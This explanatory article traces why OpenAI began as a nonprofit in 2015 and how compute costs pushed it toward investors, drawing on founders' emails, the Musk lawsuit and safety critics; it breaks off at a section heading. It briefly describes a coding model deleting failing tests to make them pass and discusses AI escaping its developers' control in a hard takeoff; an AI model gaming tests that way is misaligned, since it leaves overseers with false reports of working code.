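# Why AI safety researchers have argued for working outside large commercial companies: OpenAI's founding reasons and the independent institutes

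## What safety work is, and who did it before OpenAI

AI safety is the research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since before 2015, some people in the field have argued that this work should not depend on companies that make money by selling AI. Partly for that reason, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders meant to build the most advanced systems themselves, with no investors to repay, but by 2019 it had taken on investors. The other approach is to work at independent institutes, which study or test AI but neither sell leading models nor belong to a company that does.

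### The terms

Safety researchers worry most about the harm that would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described much the same thing as "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". A single program that could do the desk work of lawyers, engineers and civil servants as well as they do would qualify. AlphaGo, the program from the London laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was not AGI because it could only play Go.

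Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells a coding model to make all of a program's tests pass, and the model deletes the tests that fail, it has followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose. In a coding tool, this is a nuisance that somebody will soon notice. Alignment researchers worry about the same failure in a system so capable that its operators can't catch or correct it.

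Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. For example, a tester might build a mock company network with a known weakness and record how often the model breaks in without help. Safety work also includes alignment research, and a mathematician can do some of the theory with pen and paper. Evaluators have to run the model, so they need the developer's consent if the developer keeps it on its own servers.

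A frontier company trains the most capable AI models. One example is Google DeepMind, the subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet that makes the Gemini models. These companies differ from everyone else largely in how much compute they have, meaning the computing power used to train and run models. Even AlphaGo, which played only one board game, ran on 48 specialised Google-designed processors when it beat Lee Sedol.

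The remaining two terms, "nonprofit" and "public benefit corporation", are legal. A nonprofit has no owners who may take its surplus. OpenAI's 2015 founding charter, which Elon Musk's lawyers showed to a jury in 2026, contained the standard promise that it was "not organised for the private gain of any person", as Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports. A nonprofit can pay high salaries and charge for its services, but it cannot sell shares, which is the usual way to raise very large sums. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can sell shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. Its investors may still expect a return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation.

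### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI safety should be independent of large companies may mean any of three things.

- The building claim: organisations outside commerce should build AGI, so that nobody who controls it has a financial reason to release it too early or to keep its benefits for a few.
- The research claim: people outside the companies should do safety research, so that they can choose their questions, and publish the answers, without regard to a product.
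- The checking claim: outsiders should test the companies' models, because a firm that judges its own product has an interest in the verdict.

OpenAI's founders made the building claim. OpenAI wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and the founders hoped OpenAI would become that institution. Most independent institutes make the research and checking claims. They do not propose to train a frontier model themselves, and many assume companies will keep doing so.

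The distinction matters because an objection to one claim may not apply to the others. OpenAI's turn to investors counts against the claim about building AGI, or at least against the hope that donations could pay for the work. It is not a reason to stop outsiders from testing OpenAI's models, and arguably it strengthens the case for testing them. The three kinds of work also require different resources. Building AGI takes compute on the scale of the largest companies. Research takes salaries and a more modest amount of compute, though some of it also requires a close look at models that only the companies have. Checking may need the least money, but it requires either a company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

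A person can also accept one of these claims without accepting the rest as a political package. Someone could think Google is the best available builder of AGI and still want outsiders to test what Google builds. A researcher at a frontier company can consistently hold that outsiders should check the company's work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a well-known institute in Berkeley, California, now falls outside all three. It holds that the leading companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and that the default outcome is human extinction. It therefore argues that all AI development should stop until alignment is solved, and on that view the legal form of the organization building the AI hardly matters.

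### The field up to early 2015

MIRI is also the oldest of these bodies. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI about as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within about three years. By MIRI's own account, he saw that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, which did not become known as alignment until more than a decade later.

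The early Singularity Institute still planned to build advanced AI itself. When it obtained tax-exempt status as a public charity, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave its long-term purpose as designing and teaching a "seed AI" that would improve itself into the first AI beyond human level. A nonprofit had therefore made a version of OpenAI's argument for building AI well over a decade before OpenAI did, though it had far too little money to act on it. From 2000 to 2006, the mission on the institute's tax form was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to Timelines Wiki, the wording changed in 2007.

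In the following years, the institute mostly produced ideas and a community. Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts that led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute co-founded and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. From 2013, under its present name, it concentrated on foundational mathematical problems relevant to alignment.

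Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in April 2024, was part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Its director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its staff studied large questions about humanity's prospects, with AI as one topic among several. Bostrom co-edited a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks for Oxford University Press, and Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on AI. A third organization, the Future of Life Institute, was founded in March 2014 as a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology and makes grants. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

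None of these organisations could have trained a leading AI system, and by 2015 only the Singularity Institute had planned to. In December 2015, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* described "little practical effort" to address the dangers of super-intelligent AI, despite public worry about them.

DeepMind pursued the same goal commercially. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building AGI, when few people in industry thought that aim respectable. The company had close ties to the safety institutes, and the people who feared AGI were to some extent the same people who set out to build it. Hassabis met his first important investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel sponsored and that both groups attended. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser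 to it before he helped found the Future of Life Institute.

DeepMind's difficulty was money. *DeepMind往事* (Huxiu, 2026), an essay that draws on a biography of Hassabis and a documentary, gives the amounts it raised. Thiel's side invested $2.3 million for nearly half of the shares, and Musk, whom Hassabis met through Thiel, added $5 million. A round in 2013 raised $25 million, more than half of it from a representative of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. DeepMind was also losing to Google in the competition for talent. When the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and his students auctioned their tiny company in 2012, DeepMind bid about $10 million, a huge sum for a firm of its size, but Google won with $44 million. The purchase also brought Google Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's first research director three years later.

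### Why the sale of DeepMind mattered so much

Google bought DeepMind in late January 2014. AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), carried the company's confirmation on 27 January, along with reports of a price between $400 million and $500 million. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby puts the price at $650 million in *不得用於軍事用途、控制權被削弱…Google吞下顧慮收購DeepMind都因他*, an extract from the Chinese edition. Although Google now owned DeepMind, the founders kept a good deal of operating freedom and asked for an ethics board.

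Many observers saw little in Google's purchase of DeepMind beyond better products. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, presented the deal as a step towards predicting what users want before they ask for it. People who expected AGI saw it quite differently, because Google already had Hinton's group and its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, which dated from 2011. The purchase added the best-known company with AGI as its stated goal, and Google had the money and compute to supply all three. Hardly any charity or start-up could match that spending. Mallaby writes that DeepMind's staff costs soon reached $260 million a year, about six times what the company had spent in total over its first three years.

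Mallaby recounts in *拒絕特斯拉和SpaceX收購 他打臉馬斯克* that Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's investment firm, told Musk at a party in Los Angeles that DeepMind was about to be sold. Musk answered that one giant company should not control AGI. The two men called Hassabis in London from a closet and offered him other buyers. Hassabis replied that Tesla's cash flow could not support DeepMind's research and that SpaceX did not have the computing power. Nosek later said ruefully that the people who cared most about AI could not pay for it.

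The scene rests partly on Nosek's memory. If he has the offers right, Musk was objecting at that point to Google's control, not to commerce itself, since Tesla and SpaceX are commercial companies and he ran both. The fear of a single leader seems to have come before the preference for a nonprofit.

Whether DeepMind had to sell is debatable. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's biography, concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, and that Musk's ability to raise the money without Thiel looked doubtful. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough, though with difficulty. In 2014, however, no AI laboratory had yet done so.

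The purchase alarmed people who believed that AGI might arrive and that whoever had it first could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. In that case, who led would matter more than almost anything the leader promised. Private emails from the period show that OpenAI's founders held both beliefs. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In September 2017 Sutskever and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Both emails are among the court exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

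These letters are better evidence than what Musk has said since. In July 2026 he described Google's hold on AI at the time as nearly total, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then he was running a competitor to OpenAI and had recently lost a lawsuit against it. He probably overstated Google's hold, because Facebook had also courted DeepMind and good researchers worked at many universities. It was also far from obvious in 2015 that there was a race for Google to lead. MIT Technology Review thought that machines would need much more than deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, to reach the intelligence of a toddler. But even if AGI was far off, the worry required only that Google be ahead if it came, which was reasonable to believe after January 2014.

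Today a few very large companies do most frontier training, and each has its own safety staff. OpenAI has an internal safety board that reviews new models before release (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Google DeepMind, which absorbed Google Brain in 2023, is still among those companies, though Hassabis handed over its daily management in August 2026 and became its chair (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it can draw on a parent company with ample cash (Axios, *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

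## Why OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that someone other than Google should develop AI first. He suggested that Y Combinator could start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. According to the copy in Internal Tech Emails, the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would earn as much as those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

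Much of what the founders wrote to each other over the following year is now public, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and OpenAI published more emails in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Each side chose its emails to help win the dispute, so the record is incomplete. It is still the best evidence of what the founders thought, and franker than their public announcement.

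### The argument, step by step

Put together, the emails of May and June 2015 and the announcement of 11 December make this argument:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. Somebody will therefore build it first, and it matters who.
3. As things stand, that will probably be Google.
4. An organisation without shareholders can put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.
5. So people who care about the outcome should create such an organisation and try to get there first.

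Altman asserted the first premise without arguing for it. He did not think it ruled out regulation, and wrote that the new lab would "aggressively support" regulation. In June he was planning to publish a letter, once the lab was under way, on the constraints the world needed. MIRI, which now demands a halt, assumes that he was wrong, or at least that people should try to achieve one before concluding that they can't.

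The second and third premises came from the fear of Google that followed its purchase of DeepMind. Only the fourth calls for a nonprofit, and the founders stated it most clearly in public. OpenAI announced that its research would be free from financial obligations so it could better focus on a positive human impact. Altman made the contrast with Google explicit in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. He said that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company, it could concentrate on what its founders believed was best for humanity instead of on enriching shareholders.

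This claim is about what such an organisation is free to do, which does not guarantee that the organisation will do it. Within days of the launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that removing a financial incentive does not remove the potential for things to go wrong (republished by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He also asked who would define the "good outcome for all" that OpenAI promised.

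The case for a nonprofit also depended on a premise that the founders did not spell out in 2015, that a charity could compete with Google. Sutskever gave a reason to believe this in an email to Musk on 19 February 2016. He wrote that AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas, and that top people produce powerful ideas. Large clusters of computers were well worth having but "play a less important role". If he was right, a few dozen excellent researchers funded by donations had a real chance. OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about compute within about a year and a half, which is why they came to need investors.

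### Spreading power and attracting researchers

The founders wanted to spread AI's power widely as well as prevent accidents. In an email of 24 June 2015, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In April 2016, Musk wrote to an aide that it was wise to make sure no one company or person controlled AI's power, and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

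That worry differs from alignment, because a system perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator would be dangerous. The announcement dealt much more with sharing AI's benefits than with controlling machines. It warned that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" but did not elaborate. The Future of Life Institute republished the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). In that version, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible", without the reference to safety.

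The nonprofit form also helped the founders recruit. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that the announcement mostly had to appeal to researchers. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group", and he thought that talking about humanity winning, rather than any one company, was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk was blunter on 8 December: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The second paragraph of the published text accordingly ended with the hope that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best in the field. On launch day, when DeepMind was reportedly preparing counteroffers, Altman said the recruits were in good spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

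The announcement was therefore a recruiting document as well as a statement of reasons, so the private emails are better evidence where they differ from it. This doesn't show that the founders were insincere. Altman had proposed a nonprofit in May, when there was nobody to recruit, and a moral purpose attracts people partly because they believe in it.

Altman also had a more ordinary reason for liking nonprofits. In October 2015 he launched a research lab at Y Combinator that OpenAI was originally going to be part of. In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) wrote that start-ups are poorly suited to work with a very long time horizon, work on very open-ended questions, and technology "that shouldn't be owned by any one company". He said he would be happy if some projects took 25 years. Only his point about ownership has much to do with the danger of AI, since the other two would apply equally to basic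 physics.

### How the design was meant to remove conflicts of interest

Altman's June email described the proposed lab in some detail, and Musk answered "Agree on all". Most of the design dealt with ways that someone's private interests could distort decisions about AI.

The first reason was ownership. In an ordinary company, shareholders own whatever the researchers invent, and the directors are supposed to make those shares valuable. Altman wanted a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Nobody would get richer if the foundation released a system early or charged a high price for it.

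Somebody would still have to decide what was good for the world. Altman proposed a governing board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The board would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. He thought the person running the research team probably should not sit on the board, which would have kept the head of the lab from judging its work. By 20 November, the plan was for the board of what Altman still called "YC AI" to start with himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would go on to direct the research. These three would choose two outsiders by majority vote. The new plan gave up much of the separation between the board and the research team. Lin's question about who defines the good outcome applies to both versions, since no one outside the group had a say in who sat on the board.

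Pay was a harder problem. Good researchers could get rich at Google or a start-up, and Altman did not want to hire only people who were indifferent to money. But staff who held shares in the lab would gain from anything that made its technology more profitable, including a reckless release. His solution was a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, which owns small stakes in hundreds of young companies. Staff could still become rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which Altman expected to remove "some of the conflict". The early offer letters promised 0.25 percent of each Y Combinator batch for which the researcher was present. VentureBeat reported the same combination of salary and equity when Altman launched the wider research lab in October.

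"Some of the conflict" was accurate, because a researcher with a stake in hundreds of start-ups has at least a slight interest in what those start-ups can do with AI. Musk then suggested making a cash bonus the default, which staff could convert into stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, his rocket company. By February 2016 OpenAI was making offers on roughly those terms. SpaceX stock would be just as unrelated to the research, but it would give staff a financial interest in a company controlled by Musk, one of OpenAI's two co-chairs.

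The November plan's bylaws would also have barred anyone from releasing technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity" without the board's consent, and the researchers' employment contracts would have referred to the rule. Scientists make their names by publishing, so even in a lab without shareholders, a researcher who finds something hazardous has a personal reason to think it is fine to share. In October Altman had promised researchers at the wider lab "full discretion" over when to release their work, along with a process for technology that could be dangerous. The November bylaw would have given the board the final decision on such technology.

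The founders favoured openness for everything else. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Publishing would prevent OpenAI from building up a lead that nobody else knew about, as a company that keeps its results secret can. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also already presenting their latest work at conferences and releasing some of their code, so a lab that did not publish would have struggled to hire anyone from those companies.

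### Musk's doubts about the structure

On 20 November, Musk replied to the plan for the board and the bylaws. He thought the lab should be independent of Y Combinator, with its support but not as "what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought the structure was not optimal, because a salary from a nonprofit together with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the ordinary American form of company, with shareholders.

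He did not explain further, but the disagreement seems to be about whether researchers should gain financially from the lab's success. Altman wanted to separate researchers' wealth from the lab's results so that nobody had a reason to exploit those results for money. Musk probably saw this separation as a weakness, because people whose wealth doesn't depend on the lab have less reason to make it succeed. Both views are reasonable, but they conflict because an incentive to make the lab succeed is also an incentive to sell what it makes.

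Altman's immediate reply, if he sent one, is not among the published emails. Looking back, OpenAI (2024) says its leaders felt that a nonprofit was the right path at the time, but later realised that the structure would have to change to attract capital. The company published the exchange while fighting Musk's lawsuit, under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. One tentative email is not enough to support that claim about 2015. On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft that described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". According to a message Brockman sent in July 2017, Musk still thought that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on.

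Musk has also simplified the story. He testified in 2026 that "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," and that a dispute with Google's co-founder Larry Page had spurred him on (Quartz, 2026). The emails suggest that he first preferred something else and then accepted Altman's idea. Brockman, who as OpenAI's president has his own interest in the history, also attributes the idea to Altman. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in 2026, he said that starting as a nonprofit "made perfect sense", but that no existing corporate structure fully fits OpenAI's mission. Musk alleged a betrayal in court, but an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported.

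### The dispute over openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander, who shared the founders' fear of AI, raised a more serious objection to openness. He argued on Slate Star Codex that giving away AI research could get everyone killed.

He argued that full openness would let the least careful person in the world decide when an AI is switched on, and he asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and he will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, he loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch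 the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

The argument depends on two assumptions, which Alexander stated openly. The first is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in ability. His example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. The second is that a powerful AI is difficult to control. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many AIs of about equal strength, the main question will be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes sense.

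But he doubted that openness was worth much even then. If AI advances slowly, a government will notice a company that is becoming too powerful and can regulate it or break it up, as American officials had threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI advances so fast that its owner can overpower a government before anyone reacts, publishing the research could give that power to a villain. So publishing everything seemed to be the wrong response to the fear of concentrated power, whether AI advanced slowly or quickly.

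This is a good argument, though it relies on governments to do a lot in the slow case. Alexander also thought a world run by Google would be unwelcome but nowhere near as bad as extinction. Someone who feared an "AGI dictatorship" as much as the founders did might see a smaller difference between the two, and accept more risk of an accident to avoid a dictatorship.

The founders answered him only in private. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published copy, sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever accepted the argument in his reply, which is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes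 it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

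OpenAI has since cited this exchange as proof that Musk understood the mission did not require it to open-source AGI. That reading of the email is correct, but the public had heard something very different. Altman had told Levy a few weeks earlier that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Brockman was more careful in March 2016, when he told a Wired fact-checker that OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research but might hold back a potentially dangerous technology.

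Sutskever's answer doesn't address a hard takeoff, the case Alexander cared about most. A lab can stop publishing as AI approaches only if it can tell that AI is close, and a hard takeoff by definition comes with little warning. By then the lab may already have published most of what Dr. Amoral needs. His answer also changes the argument for a nonprofit. Nobody has to trust OpenAI very much if everyone has the science, but if OpenAI keeps the science and promises to share the benefits, one organisation controls the most powerful AI and the public has to rely on the character of its board for protection. The June design centred on such a board, but the founders' public case for spreading power relied heavily on openness.

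Safety researchers disagreed about how open AI development should be. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted disagreement both within the field and outside it, and thought that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. Nick Bostrom, whose work had shaped Alexander's view, wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that more openness looked mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its strategic effects in the medium and long term were complex. Hibbard (2016) replied directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the amount of computing needed for the first human-level AI to matter. If that amount is large enough, Alexander's Dr. Amoral cannot simply download the plans and run them at home,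 although another big company could.

### Rivalry without investors

Nonprofit status freed OpenAI from a duty to shareholders but not from competition, which was present before the launch. In November 2015, Brockman's draft announcement apparently mentioned $100 million in funding. Musk told him to use a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The founders announced $1 billion in commitments and said in the same sentence that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

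Ten weeks after the launch, on 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. He guessed that it might not pass 50 percent within two or three years but would probably pass 10 percent. He wanted to give the organisation "a high sense of urgency" and to get a significant result within six to nine months to show key researchers that OpenAI was serious. Sutskever listed several problems that the field still had to solve to reach human-level AI, but he agreed that a conventionally significant result was possible in that time.

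Three days later, when Brockman asked for guidance on pay, Musk told him to go higher, saying OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

At this point OpenAI had no investors, product or revenue. The urgency came from its founding argument. Someone who believes that AI is inevitable, that the first to build it will gain enormous power, and that the likely first builder is dangerous has a strong reason to hurry, however they are funded. A nonprofit with a mission to build AI first may therefore rush much as a company would, and its staff may find the pressure harder to resist because they see slowing down as a moral failure and not only a commercial one.

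The emails show that the pressure to race existed before investors arrived, but they are limited as evidence. The haste in them concerns hiring and getting results, and Musk warned in the same message against rushing to hire weak talent. Nobody in them proposes skipping a safety test, and in early 2016 OpenAI had no system dangerous enough to need one. Most of them also come from Musk, who was unusually competitive.

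### Did another competitor make the race worse?

Critics thought that founding OpenAI had increased the danger. The fullest version of this argument is *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong essay from shortly after the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money. It claims that DeepMind had been the standout laboratory, with a lead comfortable enough that it could have stopped to check its work if it came close to something really dangerous. With a credible rival, it no longer has time to do that. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep the other from finishing first, and each can see that the other has the same reason. The essay concludes that competition makes DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that publishing the research invites still more competitors.

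The essay also considers whether neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence, which its author thought more likely. In that case, OpenAI still did harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from institutes such as MIRI that worked directly on alignment. The author acknowledged that OpenAI employed careful safety researchers who did real work, but could not see how it made sense for one organisation to do that work while also trying to advance AI.

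The founders' most basic answer was that the race would happen with or without them. Brockman recalls in Stratechery's interview that he wanted to help AI go even slightly better than it would without him, which is a sensible aim only for someone who takes the race as given. Alexander partly accepted this. People in the field had told him that competition was already intensifying, and he thought OpenAI might be a desperate and risky attempt by Dr. Good to get far enough ahead to do some safety research.

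They also argued, more ambitiously, that several competitors are safer than one. Altman told Levy that just as humanity contains its bad actors because most people are good, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. A single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would have nothing to counteract it. Brockman told Wired's fact-checker that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. Having many AIs protects against misuse, provided that they are about equal and obey their owners. It gives little protection against the failure described by Alexander and the LessWrong essay, in which developers cannot control their systems, because several uncontrolled systems are no safer than one.

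Brockman had also hoped that a neutral, collaborative lab would reduce the rivalry. The February emails and the reported counteroffers are evidence that it didn't. The counteroffers suggest that DeepMind saw OpenAI as a competitor from the first day.

How much harm OpenAI did by adding a competitor depends on what DeepMind would have done with its lead. The critics assumed that a leading laboratory would slow down when it mattered, while the founders thought that DeepMind or Google might use the lead to take power. No one could test either belief in 2015, and OpenAI's existence soon made it impossible to observe how DeepMind would behave with an unchallenged lead.

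## Why OpenAI took investors: the cost of compute, 2016 to 2019

In September 2016, nine months after its launch, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for computing power. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the draft terms that Altman sent Musk on 16 September. Microsoft would supply computing with a list price of $60 million over three years on Azure, its cloud service, and OpenAI would pay $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try three Microsoft software products, give feedback, and help to "evangelize" them and Azure among other developers.

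Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Altman said he had reacted the same way to the promotional clause, and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He said OpenAI had first wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time, but the researchers wanted more certainty that the machines would be available. Musk preferred no contract, with "no certainty either way". Within days, his aide Sam Teller reported a revised $50 million deal that either side could end at any time, with no promotion. Musk accepted, provided that Microsoft didn't use the deal in its advertising.

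OpenAI had no investors at this point, but the company offering help still wanted something in return. Musk could be particular about the terms because OpenAI could have managed without the deal. The researchers wanted guaranteed computing capacity, which was an early sign that OpenAI would not be able to manage without such deals for long.

### Why single large experiments began to matter

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. On 12 June 2017 he sent a very different assessment. A laboratory can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. According to Sutskever, a large cluster had until recently helped only with the first, so academic groups could compete with Google, which could run more experiments than a university but not bigger ones.

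Then several research groups worked out how to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors. An experiment could now be 100 times larger than one machine could handle and still finish in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

His example was OpenAI's attempt to master Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five. Each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks, within one or two months. Musk answered that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint".

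A month later, in an email titled "The business of building AGI", Sutskever argued that a laboratory's discoveries are limited by how much its hardware can compute in about a week. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but expected researchers with enough hardware to find them.

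He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also hoped to get ahead of Google by securing exclusive access to new chips from Cerebras, a hardware start-up.

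In the same email, Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and OpenAI to solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system) by the end of August. Neither happened. His view that compute would decide who could compete has held up much better, and if anything he underestimated the cost. Microsoft alone has invested more than $100 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, although that sum covers far more than the hardware for one system.

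### What donations could pay for

OpenAI has said it received less than $45 million in donations from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, about $135 million in all. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives Musk's total as $38 million, the usual figure at the 2026 trial, which is consistent with OpenAI's upper limit.

OpenAI received about 13.5 percent of the $1 billion in commitments that its founders had announced. Musk had privately promised to cover any shortfall, which, taken literally, would have required about $900 million from him. But the founders had not expected to spend much of the money in the first few years, and nobody set a date for paying the rest.

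The table compares the donations with the sums in the emails.

| Item | Amount | Compared with donations of $135 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPUs, bought and run for a year (Sutskever's upper estimate, 2017) | $18 million | About one-eighth |
| DeepMind's operating costs in 2016, without compute | About $250 million | Nearly twice as much |
| OpenAI's 2015 pledge | $1 billion | About 7 times as much |
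| Sutskever's upper estimate for the hardware to build AGI | $10 billion | About 74 times as much |

The DeepMind figure comes from an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since moved to Tesla, sent Musk in January 2018. The figure is close to the $260 million a year that Mallaby gives for DeepMind's staff. At DeepMind's spending rate, all the donations OpenAI received would have lasted about six and a half months, leaving nothing for computers.

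OpenAI could easily afford the next step but not the ones after it. If the $18 million for the first year of expansion had doubled every year, the total would have reached $126 million after three years and $270 million after four, twice what donors gave. Even the full $1 billion would have run out in the sixth year. Sutskever did not give a rate, so doubling is only an illustration, but any steady exponential growth would have exhausted the money before long.

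OpenAI also needed money to pay staff. In early 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. At $300,000 each, the 200 people Sutskever wanted by 2020 would have cost $60 million a year. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay. Shares in a growing company would have helped, but OpenAI was a nonprofit and had none to offer.

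### The 2017 negotiation over control

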